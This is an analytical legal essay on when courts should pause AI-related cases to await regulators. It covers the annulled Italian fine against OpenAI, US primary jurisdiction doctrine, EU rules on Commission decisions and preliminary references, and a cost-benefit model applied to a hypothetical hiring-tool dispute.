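The GDPR has a "one-stop-shop" rule for companies that handle personal data across EU borders. Such a company deals mainly with its lead authority, which drafts the decisions and must try to agree on them with the other national authorities concerned. The others can still handle purely local cases, take urgent temporary measures, or act if the lead authority declines a case. A company with no establishment in the EU, such as OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT, can't use this rule, so every national authority can pursue it.

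| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 20 March 2023 | A data breach lets some users see the titles of other people's conversations |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up an Irish subsidiary |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante issues its temporary ban, which it suspends on 11 April |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante formally opens proceedings that could lead to a fine |
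| 15 February 2024 | Ireland's data protection authority recognizes the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment and so becomes lead authority |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million |
| 21 March 2025 | A court in Rome suspends the fine, on condition that OpenAI provides a guarantee for the full amount |
| 18 March 2026 | The same court annuls the whole decision |

The Garante had opened its inquiry after press reports about the March 2023 bug, but its decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), covered much more than the breach. The authority found that OpenAI had not reported the breach to it, had not identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data, had told people too little about how it used their data, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also faulted the company for not running an information campaign that the Garante had ordered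 in 2023, and ordered a new one lasting six months.

OpenAI raised ten objections. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) accepted the first, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority. It did not examine the other nine or decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. The judge held that the Garante had lawfully opened the proceedings in January 2024, but should have sent the file to Ireland as soon as the Irish authority recognized the subsidiary, 20 days later.

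The GDPR has no provision for a company that acquires an EU establishment in the middle of a case, so the judge turned to guidance. In 2019, French and Swedish regulators had asked the Board when an authority's competence becomes fixed in such cases, and suggested several possible moments, from the arrival of a complaint to the final decision. The Board chose the final decision, writing in *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019) that if a company creates its first EU establishment before then, "every pending proceeding" moves to that country's authority.

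The Garante thought that this applied only to ongoing breaches, so it had sent those matters to Ireland and kept the ones it regarded as finished. It relied on the Board's statement that the questions "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". The judge answered that "mainly" doesn't mean "only". In her view the Board was describing when the problem usually comes up, since a company is more likely to move during a long infringement than a short one. She added that authorities need to know who is competent before they examine the merits, and that the Garante's approach would reverse that order. Other national authorities had also passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

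Her reading of the opinion is strong, mostly because "every pending proceeding" leaves little room for exceptions. There is some evidence, though, that the regulators read it more narrowly. A footnote in the May 2024 report of the Board's ChatGPT taskforce, which Cross-Border Data Forum quotes, mentions transferring cases only for infringements that are continuing or continuous. Her point about the order of questions is weaker. The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a breach, so OpenAI's deadline passed around 23 March 2023, and no trial is needed to establish that.

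The judge acknowledged that the opinion is not a primary source of EU law but called it an authoritative guide to interpretation. The opinion binds no court, yet the parties were arguing about one adverb in it, with €15 million at stake.

### Whether anyone can still judge ChatGPT's launch

Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, the judgment's main critics, argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the judge took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over. In their view, a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country. OpenAI's alleged breaches at launch came before it had an establishment in Ireland. If Ireland has no power over that period and every other authority has lost its own, no authority can punish any breaches from that time.

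They use DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, to show how this could be repeated. About a dozen European authorities are investigating it separately because it has no EU establishment. If it opened a real office and had it recognized a month before the first fine, the Rome court's reasoning would defeat that fine and all the pending ones. The Board foresaw companies shopping for a convenient regulator and insisted that an establishment be real and lasting. That requirement rules out sham offices but not a real office opened at a convenient time.

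The law firm ADVANT Nctm takes the opposite view in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), arguing that the file "merely changes hands" and that the Irish authority will presumably deal with the alleged breaches. The Board's opinion supports this reading, since it provides that a transferred proceeding will continue under the new lead authority, which can use the evidence the first one gathered. The Board also describes the lead authority as competent for the cross-border processing "carried out by" the company, without giving a starting date.

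The reply seems slightly better on the text. A proceeding can hardly "continue" in Ireland if Ireland must ignore everything the proceeding was about. But the Board can only interpret the GDPR, and an opinion can't give Ireland a power that it lacks under the regulation. Christakis and Monga would like the Court of Justice to settle the point. A national court would have to send it a preliminary reference, which is a question about the meaning of EU law.

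The reply has little support in practice so far. Cross-Border Data Forum reviewed the record in March 2026, more than two years after Ireland took the lead, and found that no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. Critics of the Irish authority expect little from it. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* cites the privacy group noyb, which calculated that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it announced against large companies. But billions of euros of those fines are still under appeal, so the figure mostly reflects slow litigation.

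The judgment may not be final. It comes from a single judge at first instance, and she split the legal costs because the questions were new. The day after the ruling, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal, and in early June PPC Land wrote that the case could still go to the Court of Cassation. No news of an appeal had emerged by early December 2026, though the Garante could have filed one without press coverage.

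A court that waits for a regulator's decision can delay a case for years without getting an answer. If a group of Italian users had sued OpenAI in January 2024 and the judge had paused their case until the Garante's decision was secure, they would have waited almost 26 months and ended with no finding on any of their complaints. This risk is greater when a court waits for a decision against a particular company than when it waits for general guidance, because an authority that loses a case can still publish its reading of the law. The one-stop-shop rule also divides work among regulators, not courts. If the critics are right about the gap, a private lawsuit may be the only way left to get a ruling on ChatGPT's launch, which is a good reason not to pause one.

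### When two regulators disagree

In the hiring dispute, the data protection authority wants recruiters to watch the recordings and the equality body wants to hide applicants' faces and voices. The judge could deal with the conflict in this order:

1. **Compare the questions.** The data protection authority is explaining what makes human review real, and the equality body how to reduce bias. Only the first bears directly on the claim that nobody reviewed the applications. Both matter if the judge has to decide how the chain may use the tool in future.
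2. **Check who is competent.** She should find out which statute gives each regulator its role. If the company operates across the EU, she should also ask which authority leads and whether that could change before a final decision.
3. **Look for decisions as well as guidance.** An authority may already have ruled on this tool at another employer. She needs to know whether that ruling is under appeal, and on what grounds.
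4. **Put the same written questions to both.** Each regulator should see the other's answer, and the parties should be able to comment. If one doesn't reply by the deadline, she carries on without it.
5. **Find out what they disagree about.** If it is a fact, such as whether recruiters who see applicants' faces really score them differently, she can hear evidence. If it is how to balance two policy aims, she should give more weight to the regulator that the legislature put in charge of that balance. If it is the meaning of the law, she has to decide it herself or, in the EU, consider a preliminary reference.
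6. **Wait only for a joint answer with a believable date.** Two regulators that have merely promised to talk have given her nothing to wait for.

The conflict may also be smaller than it looked. Both regulators might be satisfied if a recruiter read the full transcript before seeing the score, and the judge could ask them whether they would be.

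## The legal grounds for pausing a case

The judge needs a legal ground to pause the applicants' case, and the usefulness of a regulator's guidance isn't enough. American judges have a doctrine for questions that an agency could answer first. European judges have strict rules about contradicting the Commission's decisions on particular companies, but those rules don't cover guidance. European judges can also refer questions of EU law to a higher court and wait for its answer.

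### Primary jurisdiction

The American doctrine of primary jurisdiction lets a court pause or dismiss a case so that an agency can address an issue within its special competence. The name is misleading because the court has jurisdiction and is only choosing not to use it yet. Santaguida (2007), in *The Primary Jurisdiction Two-Step*, calls the doctrine a cousin of the abstention doctrines, under which federal courts leave some issues to state courts or state agencies.

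The leading case was about the price of shipping napalm. In the 1940s and in 1950, three railroads carried 211 shipments of steel bomb casings for the US Army. The casings contained napalm gel but not the bursters and fuses needed to ignite it. The railroads wanted the high rate that their tariff, or published price list, set for "incendiary bombs", while the government wanted to pay the lower rate for gasoline in steel drums. A lower court treated this as an ordinary question about the meaning of a document and ruled for the railroads.

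In *United States v. Western Pacific Railroad* (1956), the Supreme Court held that the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated freight rates, should have first considered whether the high rate for dangerous cargo applied to bombs without fuses. Justice Harlan reasoned that the rate must have reflected the cost of handling, supervising and insuring such cargo, so the answer depended on whether bombs without fuses caused the same costs. The agency knew how it had weighed those costs, and a court ruling without that knowledge would be engaged in "judicial guesswork".

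Harlan said there was no fixed formula, so a court has to ask whether the reasons for the doctrine, mainly expertise and uniformity, apply to the case before it. He also said that a court doesn't need to refer a question if the agency has already answered it or explained the factors behind the answer, which helps the applicants. The judge therefore has no reason to wait for final guidance on any point that the regulator settled in an earlier document.

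The chain could argue that "human review" is like "incendiary bombs", a simple phrase whose meaning depends on how an industry works. The argument has some merit, but the Interstate Commerce Commission knew the reasons behind the rate because it had the exclusive power to rule on it. Legislators wrote the rule on human review, so the regulator may know far more than the judge about recruiters but no more about what the legislators meant.

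In *Arsberry v. State of Illinois*, Judge Richard Posner (2001) argued that courts use the name "primary jurisdiction" for two different doctrines. In the original doctrine, only the agency may decide an issue, and the lawsuit must stop until it does. Posner thought "exclusive agency jurisdiction" was a better name for this. In the looser doctrine, the court has the power to decide the issue, alone or together with the agency, but asks for the agency's view because the agency knows more. Posner compared this to inviting an amicus brief, or to appointing the agency as a special master, an outsider who helps a court with a difficult issue.

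His own case shows the difference. Prisoners and their families challenged deals that gave phone companies a monopoly on calls from Illinois prisons and jails in return for half the revenue. Neither version of the doctrine blocked the claim that the companies and the prisons had colluded, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had no authority to approve collusion and nothing suggested that it knew anything useful about the subject. But the claim that prisoners paid discriminatory rates belonged to the telephone regulators, because it required comparing regulated rates.

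The hiring dispute fits only the looser version, since the regulator has no exclusive power to decide whether a recruiter actually reviewed an application. The judge may ask for the regulator's advice, but the chain can't require her to. If the purpose of a pause is to get advice, the chain should also have to explain why a written question to the regulator wouldn't get the same advice sooner.

The end of *Chevron* weakened the argument from uniformity, one of the doctrine's two main justifications. Under *Chevron*, a single answer from the agency could produce uniform rulings across the country, but now another judge can reject that answer. The other justification, the agency's expertise, remains about as strong as before, at least where the agency has studied the facts.

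### How American courts apply the doctrine

Federal courts in the District of Columbia generally weigh four factors, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Reeves v. 7-Eleven, Inc* sets out:

- whether the question is within the conventional expertise of judges
- whether it lies particularly within the agency's discretion or requires its expertise
- whether there is a substantial danger of inconsistent rulings
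- whether anyone has already applied to the agency

Courts also consider how long the agency will take. This weighed heavily in *Reeves*, where the court lifted a pause after the FDA had repeatedly missed its own deadlines for a rule on menthol cigarettes.

On the human-review claim, these factors partly favor the chain. The question calls for both the judge's expertise and the regulator's. There is some risk of inconsistent rulings, because the court might accept a ten-second glance that the regulator later finds inadequate. Nobody has asked the regulator about this tool. The grounds for pausing the discrimination claim are weaker because courts are more familiar with that kind of claim.

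The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, uses a different list of factors. It asks whether the court needs to resolve an issue that Congress has placed under a regulatory agency's jurisdiction. The agency must be acting under a statute that regulates an industry or activity comprehensively, and the issue must require expertise or uniformity in administration.

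That test comes from the Ninth Circuit's *Syntek Semiconductor Co. v. Microchip Technology* (2002). Syntek, a Taiwanese chipmaker, wanted the court to declare its rival's copyright registration for a computer program invalid. The rival couldn't find its original source code, so it had reconstructed some from the program on its chip and submitted that to the Copyright Office. Syntek said the office's regulations didn't allow this. The appeals court paused the case so the parties could take the matter to the office, which had written the regulations and accepted the registration.

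An AI hiring case fits the *Syntek* test less easily because no federal statute gives the EEOC comprehensive authority over recruitment software. A company that sells AI for reading medical scans would have a better argument for a pause, because the FDA regulates medical devices in detail and usually reviews such software before it goes on sale.

Even if an issue passes the test, the Ninth Circuit treats efficiency as the "deciding factor" when deciding whether to pause a case. Judge McKeown (2015) explained this in *Astiana v. Hain Celestial Group*, a case about shampoo and other cosmetics labeled "natural". The buyers said the products contained synthetic ingredients. The FDA had never defined "natural" for cosmetics, and the appeals court agreed that the question suited the agency. But it said a court shouldn't wait if the agency knows about the issue and has shown no interest in it, or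 if waiting would significantly delay a ruling the court is competent to make.

The appeals court held that the trial court should have paused the case instead of dismissing it. A pause keeps the lawsuit pending, so people like the rejected applicants don't risk having to start again after the deadline for suing has passed.

The trial court later paused *Astiana*, although an FDA official had by then written that defining "natural" didn't fit the agency's current priorities. According to the Northern District of California's *Astiana v. Hain Celestial Group*, the company had requested the pause because of the FDA's role and two pending appeals on related issues. The appeals were probably the better reason, because courts of appeals have to decide their cases, while the FDA had no duty to define the word.

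The most useful precedent here is *Kane v. Chobani* (2016), a lawsuit over yogurt labels. The Ninth Circuit ordered a pause until the FDA had finished its work on the terms "natural" and "evaporated cane juice". As Carlton Fields' *Food for Thought* explains, the court relied on two signs that the agency was dealing with the matter. The FDA had written in July 2015 that it expected to issue final guidance, and in November it had asked the public for comments on "natural". So an appeals court has ordered a judge to wait for unfinished guidance, even though such guidance doesn't bind the public. The decision is unpublished and so doesn't bind later panels, but a trial court in the Northern District of California cited it within months, in *Brazil v. Dole Packaged Food* (2016).

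The regulator in the hiring dispute has already published a draft, so it is further along than the FDA was with "natural". A judge in California could reasonably follow *Kane* on the human-review claim. She would still have to consider efficiency, and *Kane* is no help when a regulator won't give a date.

People who ask for urgent protection have more to lose from the doctrine. In 2020 HD Carrier, a company that helped provide free conference calls, sued AT&T for allegedly blocking its calls and asked for an immediate order to stop. AT&T told the court that the FCC would rule by April 2021 on AT&T's complaint against one of HD Carrier's partners. In *HD Carrier, LLC v. AT&T Corp*, Judge Holcomb (2020) paused the case and refused the order, but left HD Carrier free to ask again. If the applicants sought a temporary ban on the hiring tool, a court could likewise refuse the ban and pause their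 case for several months.

### Why courts rarely pause claims of fraud and deceit

American courts have consistently refused to apply primary jurisdiction to claims based on fraud or deceit. The usual explanation is that judges have the experience to decide them. An agency's guidance seldom affects the outcome, as with the sales claims in *Click Profit*.

An agency also may be unable to provide the remedy the plaintiff wants. In *Ryan v. Chemlawn Corp* (1991), a woman sued a lawn company, claiming that its careless use of pesticides had made her and her son ill. The Seventh Circuit found that her case didn't depend on the Environmental Protection Agency's technical assessments or policies, and noted that the agency couldn't award damages. Her claim was for negligence, not fraud, but the same reasoning applies. Guidance always has this problem, because publishing it doesn't compensate anyone.

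*Astiana* seems to contradict the rule, because the Ninth Circuit thought the FDA should go first even though the buyers complained of deception. The best explanation is that nobody could tell whether the labels were false without deciding which chemical compounds count as natural. *Reeves* was also about deception, and the harmfulness of menthol cigarettes was clearly a question for the FDA. But the court in *Reeves* thought it could decide what a shop should have told its customers without waiting to see whether the agency would ban the product.

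A company shouldn't get a pause simply because its false statement was about AI. Suppose a vendor advertised its hiring tool as "tested for bias". If it ran no tests, the claim is ordinary deceit and the judge should go ahead with the case. If it ran one simple test, and the parties disagree about whether any competent engineer would call that testing, the regulator's work on bias checks becomes relevant. Even then, the judge could hear expert evidence instead of waiting.

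### Ripeness, exhaustion and control of the docket

American lawyers sometimes confuse primary jurisdiction with three other reasons for not deciding a case yet. The four differ in whether the judge has a choice and in what happens to the lawsuit.

Ripeness concerns whether a dispute has developed enough for a court to decide it. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court considered whether the issues were fit for a decision and how much hardship a delay would cause. The applicants' claims are ripe because the chain has already rejected the applicants, and unfinished guidance doesn't make that injury uncertain. A lawsuit by the chain to strike down the draft guidance would probably be unripe, since the regulator might still change it. A court normally dismisses an unripe claim instead of pausing it.

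Exhaustion applies when a person has to take a claim to an agency before going to court. Harlan contrasted it with primary jurisdiction, under which the claim properly starts in court and only one issue goes to the agency. Title VII, the main US statute against job discrimination, requires applicants to file a charge with the EEOC before they sue. If these applicants skipped that step, the chain could ask for dismissal. If they completed it, they don't also have to wait for the EEOC to write guidance. Exhaustion can be very strict. In *Arsberry*, the inmates had to use the prison complaint procedure even though they argued that it had no remedy for expensive phone calls.

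Every court also has a general power to manage its docket, the list of cases before it. The main authority is *Landis v. North American Co.* (1936). Utility holding companies had challenged a new federal law, and the government wanted their case to wait while another company's challenge went ahead as a test. The Supreme Court confirmed that a judge may pause one case for another, even if the parties and issues aren't identical. But if a pause might harm someone else, the party requesting it must show a clear case of hardship or inequity in going forward. The Court also rejected a pause that would have lasted until the test case had gone through every appeal.

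The *Landis* power is broader than primary jurisdiction because the other proceeding doesn't have to involve an expert agency. In *Leyva v. Certified Grocers of California* (1979), the Ninth Circuit said a judge may wait for court, administrative or arbitration proceedings if they seem likely to finish within a reasonable time. The chain could rely on *Landis* if its primary jurisdiction argument failed. But it would have trouble meeting the hardship requirement, because having to defend a lawsuit is not usually enough and the applicants can point to people who will apply for jobs while the tool remains in use.

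### Decisions by the European Commission

EU law has no general doctrine of primary jurisdiction. Its strictest rule on when courts must wait for regulators comes from a dispute over ice cream freezers. HB Ice Cream, later renamed Van den Bergh Foods, lent freezers to Irish shops for free on condition that they held only HB products. Masterfoods, a Mars subsidiary, wanted shops to stock its ice cream bars in them too. In 1992 the Irish High Court upheld the condition, and Masterfoods appealed to the Irish Supreme Court. In 1998, before the appeal was decided, the European Commission contradicted the High Court by deciding that the condition broke EU competition law. Van den Bergh challenged the Commission's decision in the EU courts.

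In *Masterfoods v HB Ice Cream* (2000), the Court of Justice held that a national court can't contradict a Commission decision about the same agreement, even if a lower national court had already reached the opposite result. If a company has challenged the decision in time and the national case depends on its validity, the national court should normally wait for the EU courts' final judgment, though it can instead ask the Court of Justice whether the decision is valid. A court that waits must consider interim measures to protect the parties. The EU courts didn't finally reject the challenge in *Masterfoods* until 2006, more than eight years after the Commission's decision.

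Regulation 1/2003, which governs the enforcement of EU competition law, put this rule into legislation. Article 16 also covers decisions the Commission is only contemplating, once it has formally opened proceedings. National courts must avoid conflicting with such a decision and may consider whether they need to pause the case. The DMA has a very similar provision, but the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no equivalent.

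In December 2025, the Commission opened a competition investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. A national court hearing a publisher's competition claim about the same conduct then had to consider whether its judgment might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. A copyright claim over the same articles would raise different legal questions, so Article 16 wouldn't give the court a reason to pause it.

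The chain can't use either provision to wait for guidelines. This limit makes sense because a judge who disagrees with guidelines doesn't put a company under conflicting orders. A judgment that contradicts a Commission decision could, since the decision binds the company that receives it and only the EU courts can annul it. The chain's position would change if the Commission opened competition proceedings against the hiring tool's vendor, but only for competition claims.

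Regulation 1/2003 also lets national courts ask the Commission for information or an opinion. In a notice on this cooperation, the Commission said it would try to provide information within a month and an opinion within four months. A judge can therefore find out whether a decision is on the way before pausing a competition case to wait for it.

### Parallel remedies under the GDPR

Data protection law gives the chain even less support. People can complain to an authority, sue the company, or challenge the authority's decisions in court. In case C-132/21, the Court of Justice considered what happens when someone uses more than one of these remedies.

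A shareholder in a Hungarian company asked for the sound recording of a general meeting. The company gave him only the parts in which he had spoken. He complained to the data protection authority, which rejected his complaint, and he also sued the company. The court hearing the lawsuit found that the company had infringed his right of access to his data. Another court, reviewing the authority's rejection, then had to decide whether either proceeding took priority.

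In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that people may use the GDPR's remedies before the data protection authority and the courts concurrently and independently. The GDPR gives neither priority. EU countries must arrange their procedures so that parallel cases don't undermine the consistent application of the law, which leaves room for some national rules on coordination. But if a judge paused a case whenever an authority was investigating, she would create the priority that the Court refused to recognize, and she would have even less reason to pause when a regulator was only working on guidance.

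US telecoms law handles the same problem differently. Holcomb notes in *HD Carrier* that a customer with a claim under the Communications Act may complain to the FCC or sue in federal court, but not both. This rule prevents conflicting results but forces people to choose before they know which route is faster.

A defendant might cite Article 81 of the GDPR, which allows courts to suspend cases but doesn't mention regulators' investigations or guidance. It applies when courts in different EU countries have cases on the same subject, involving the same company's processing of personal data. Any court other than the first to receive such a case may suspend its own. The article would matter if rejected applicants had already sued the chain in another EU country.

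For anything else, a judge in the EU has to look at her country's rules of procedure. Under section 148 of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure, a court may pause a case if the outcome depends on a legal relationship that another court or an administrative authority has to determine. An authority that publishes general guidance isn't determining a legal relationship between the chain and the applicants, so the section wouldn't easily cover the chain's request. The chain would have a better chance in a country where judges have wider discretion over their timetables. It might also ask for a later hearing date, which can have much the same effect as a pause.

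### A preliminary reference to the Court of Justice

A judge in the EU who is unsure what EU law means can refer the question to the Court of Justice (a preliminary reference) and pause her case until it replies, without having to rely on a regulator. Any national court may do this if it needs the answer to decide its case. A court whose rulings nobody can appeal generally must do so, unless the Court of Justice has already answered the question or the answer is obvious.

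The reply to a reference has much more authority than regulators' guidance. The national court that made the reference still decides the dispute, but it has to follow the ruling, and so do other national courts with a similar problem. A second court can therefore pause its case and wait for that ruling, if its national procedure allows. This saves it the effort of making a reference, but it has no say in the questions the first court asks.

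In *Like Company v Google*, for example, a Hungarian court paused a case about AI and sent four questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs news websites in Hungary, had sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, alleging that Google had used its articles to train the underlying models and had reproduced them in Gemini's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. Two of the questions were about whether EU copyright law allows companies to train models on press articles without permission, and the other two were about whether a chatbot's answers can infringe publishers' rights.

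Digital Policy Alert (2026) gives the dates:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2025 | The Hungarian court's request reaches the Court of Justice |
| 10 March 2026 | The Court hears the parties |
| 3 November 2026 | Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivers his opinion |
| Early December 2026 | The judges are still deliberating |

An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes an answer that the judges don't have to accept. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the judges began deliberating only after the opinion. The Hungarian court has now waited 20 months. In July 2025, Mondaq's *First ever CJEU case on generative AI and copyright* (2025) said no ruling was expected until 2027, and that forecast looks right. The size of the panel may have added to the wait. Hengeler Mueller, the law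 firm representing Google, says the case was heard by the Grand Chamber, a panel of 15 judges that the Court reserves for its more important or difficult cases.

The Hungarian court may also get no useful answer to half of its questions. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advised the Court to reject the two questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. He discussed the issue anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional. He gave fuller advice on the chatbot's answers, concluding that they may infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances. If the judges agree with him, the Hungarian court will have waited well over a year and a half without getting a ruling on training.

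The applicants' judge could avoid that problem by establishing the facts before she refers anything. Suppose she asked how long a recruiter must look at an application for the review to count. If the access logs later showed that nobody had opened the three recordings or looked at the scores, her question would have been hypothetical too. She should also check what the Court has already decided. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. That ruling might resolve enough of the case to make a reference unnecessary, though it doesn't settle what counts as real human review in hiring. The German court that referred *SCHUFA* waited almost 26 months for the ruling.

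A reference to the Court of Justice therefore makes most sense if the disputed point is purely legal, the facts are clear and many other cases depend on the answer. If the judge needs to know how recruiters work, the Court can't tell her, and she would do better to ask the regulator or hear witnesses.

The available grounds, in the United States and then the EU, are:

| Ground | What it requires | What it permits |
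|---|---|---|
| Primary jurisdiction, exclusive agency power (US) | Only the agency may decide an issue in the case | The court must stop until the agency has decided that issue |
| Primary jurisdiction, agency advice (US) | An unsettled technical or policy issue in the agency's field, and a benefit that outweighs the delay | The court may pause the case, or dismiss it if nobody loses the chance to sue again |
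| Docket control under *Landis* (US) | A proceeding that would help resolve the case, and proof of hardship if the pause might harm someone | The court may order a pause of moderate length |
| Exhaustion (US) | A law that sends the claim to an agency first | The court usually dismisses the claim until the person has gone to the agency |
| Lack of ripeness (US) | A dispute that is still too uncertain or remote to decide | The court dismisses the claim, and the person can return when the dispute has developed |
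| Regulation 1/2003 and the DMA (EU) | A Commission decision on the same conduct, or formal proceedings that may lead to one | The court may pause, and must avoid a conflicting judgment |
| Article 81 of the GDPR (EU) | An earlier court case in another EU country about the same processing by the same company | The later court may suspend its case |
| National procedure, such as section 148 in Germany | In Germany, a legal relationship that another court or an authority has to determine | The court may pause until it has that determination |
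| Preliminary reference (EU) | A question of EU law that the court needs answered to decide the case | The court pauses and then follows the Court of Justice's answer |

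## Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of ruling too soon

Most of these grounds allow a pause but don't require one, so the judge still has to decide whether waiting would do more good than harm. American courts weigh hardship and efficiency but seldom quantify either. She can't decide by a simple formula alone, but one can show what the chain would have to prove.

### A simple model

A pause is useful if the regulator's guidance arrives in time and makes a wrong ruling less likely. "Wrong" here means a ruling that the judge herself would have rejected if she had known what the regulator's staff know. It doesn't mean a ruling that the regulator dislikes. The model has six quantities:

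- q: the chance that the guidance arrives during the pause
- p0: the chance of a wrong ruling without the guidance
- p1: the chance of a wrong ruling with it
- E: the cost of a wrong ruling to everyone it affects
- c: the cost of each month of delay
- T: the expected length of the pause in months

If the judge rules now, the expected cost of a mistake is p0 × E. If she pauses the case, she has a chance q of ruling with the guidance, and the expected cost is then p1 × E. She also has a chance of 1 − q of ruling without it after all, at the original p0 × E. On average the pause therefore saves q × (p0 − p1) × E, and it costs c × T. Waiting is worth it when:

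q × (p0 − p1) × E > c × T

Dividing the left side by c gives the break-even time, which is the longest pause that pays for itself.

The gap between p0 and p1 deserves the most attention. Guidance that wouldn't change the judge's mind is no reason to wait, however soon it comes. To test this, she can sketch the ruling she would give today and ask what the regulator could say that would change it. If she can't think of anything, she should refuse the pause.

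### The hiring dispute in numbers

All the figures that follow are invented. They concern only the claim about human review.

Suppose a wrong ruling on human review would cost $60 million. Employers would pay recruiters to watch thousands of recordings for no benefit if the judge required too much review, and good candidates would keep losing jobs because of faulty scores if she required too little. Either way, the cost would build up until an appeals court or the legislature corrected her. Suppose also that she has a 35% chance of being wrong if she rules today and a 15% chance if she rules with the final guidance, which has an 80% chance of arriving during the pause. Each month of delay costs $1 million, mostly through wrongful rejections while the tool stays in use.

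The expected benefit of waiting is then 0.8 × 0.20 × $60 million, or $9.6 million, which covers the cost of a pause of up to 9.6 months. If the regulator has a poor record and won't give a date, the chance that guidance arrives might be 40% and the expected wait 18 months. The benefit falls to $4.8 million, while the cost rises to $18 million.

| Situation | q | E | c | Benefit of waiting | Break-even time |
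|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance is likely to arrive | 0.8 | $60 million | $1 million | $9.6 million | 9.6 months |
| Guidance is less likely to arrive | 0.4 | $60 million | $1 million | $4.8 million | 4.8 months |
| Likely, and interim relief halves the harm | 0.8 | $60 million | $0.5 million | $9.6 million | 19.2 months |
| Less likely, with the same interim relief | 0.4 | $60 million | $0.5 million | $4.8 million | 9.6 months |
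| Likely, but any ruling would be narrow | 0.8 | $20 million | $1 million | $3.2 million | 3.2 months |

Interim relief doubles the break-even time if the new monthly cost of waiting includes what the relief costs the chain, such as the hours its recruiters spend watching recordings. Even with that relief, the 18-month wait isn't justified, because it would cost $9 million for a benefit of $4.8 million. The chain's request is also weaker because the court could rule narrowly, and a mistake in a narrow ruling would hurt few people outside the case.

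The $60 million figure is only a rough estimate, but the judge can calculate how much a wrong ruling would have to cost to justify waiting. For an 18-month pause with a 40% chance of guidance, it would have to cost more than $225 million. The chain would have to explain how one trial court's decision about its hiring could do that much damage.

The answer is much clearer for the discrimination claim because the guidance has little bearing on it. If the guidance reduced the chance of a mistake by only 2 percentage points, the formula would justify a pause of less than one month.

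She should also redo the calculation if the guidance is late. She can't recover the months already lost, so only the remaining wait counts. If she expects to wait seven more months, the delay will cost $7 million. The guidance would save $12 million if it arrived, so she should keep waiting only if she thinks the chance of that is above about 58%.

### Losses that the formula misses

The formula compares total costs and benefits, regardless of who bears or receives them. Suppose job applicants bear $900,000 of the $1 million monthly cost, while employers get most of the $9.6 million benefit because they avoid paying for pointless reviews. A nine-month pause passes the test because its benefit exceeds its total cost by $600,000, even though applicants lose $8.1 million.

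In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, Gersen and Posner (2007) argue that the timing of a law can matter as much as its content, because it determines when benefits and costs arise and therefore which groups gain or lose. (This is Eric Posner, a law professor, not the judge who decided *Arsberry*.) They were writing about legislation and regulation, but Bruhl (2011), in *Deciding When To Decide*, describes how appeals courts also spread the costs of legal change when they choose which cases to decide and when. So the judge should work out the gains and losses for each side separately before adding them together.

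Assuming that waiting does the same harm each month also overlooks harm that nobody can undo. An applicant who stays out of work for a year may lose his home, and compensation two years later won't get it back. Evidence can also be lost during a long pause. If the vendor deletes scores after 12 months, a wrong ruling becomes more likely even if the guidance is excellent. An order to keep the records would preserve the evidence but wouldn't save the applicant's home.

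Some rights shouldn't be priced in this calculation. With a large enough E, the formula could justify making people wait years for a decision on whether an employer discriminated against them, because many other companies would find a mistaken ruling expensive. But legislators banned discrimination even where it saves employers money. The judge should first decide how long a delay is acceptable given the applicants' rights, and use the formula only to choose within that limit. Bruhl warns that decisions about managing cases depend heavily on context, so general rules for them are difficult to write and perhaps undesirable. That is another reason to treat the break-even time as a check on the judge's reasoning.

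### Research on the timing of law

The judge faces a small version of what Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social effects. By the time those effects are visible, the technology is often too embedded in society to control easily. Chesterman (2023) applies the dilemma to AI and thinks the real question about emerging technologies is when to regulate them. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because it changes quickly, people can't inspect how it works, and it spreads across many sectors, where one failure can lead to others.

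A court that rules on hiring tools this year may misunderstand how recruiters use the scores. But if it waits until 2030, retail chains may have let most of their recruiters go, making real human review very expensive to restore.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article mainly about environmental and safety hazards, concludes that the dilemma is real but less disabling than its starkest versions imply. Over the past few decades, governments have managed risks best where a new technology causes harm in a familiar way. They have had more trouble where the risk depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined.

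Both descriptions fit parts of the hiring dispute. A test that gives one group lower marks does harm in a familiar way. The dispute also raises a question about behavior, namely how much recruiters come to rely on a score after months of using it.

Employers also need to know what the law requires before they act. A requirement of "human review" is a standard, so its details are settled only when a court applies it to what somebody has already done. A rule gives the details in advance, for example by requiring a recruiter to spend two minutes on each recording. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret and courts to apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can cheaply find out how it applies to their plans. When thousands of employers face the same question, it makes sense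 for someone to work out the answer once and publish it.

This argument supports an early and precise answer, whether from the regulator or a court. If a ruling would influence twice as many employers, the damage from a wrong ruling and the harm from each month without one would both roughly double, so the break-even time would hardly change. The chain therefore can't justify a pause just by pointing out that the whole industry is waiting for the result.

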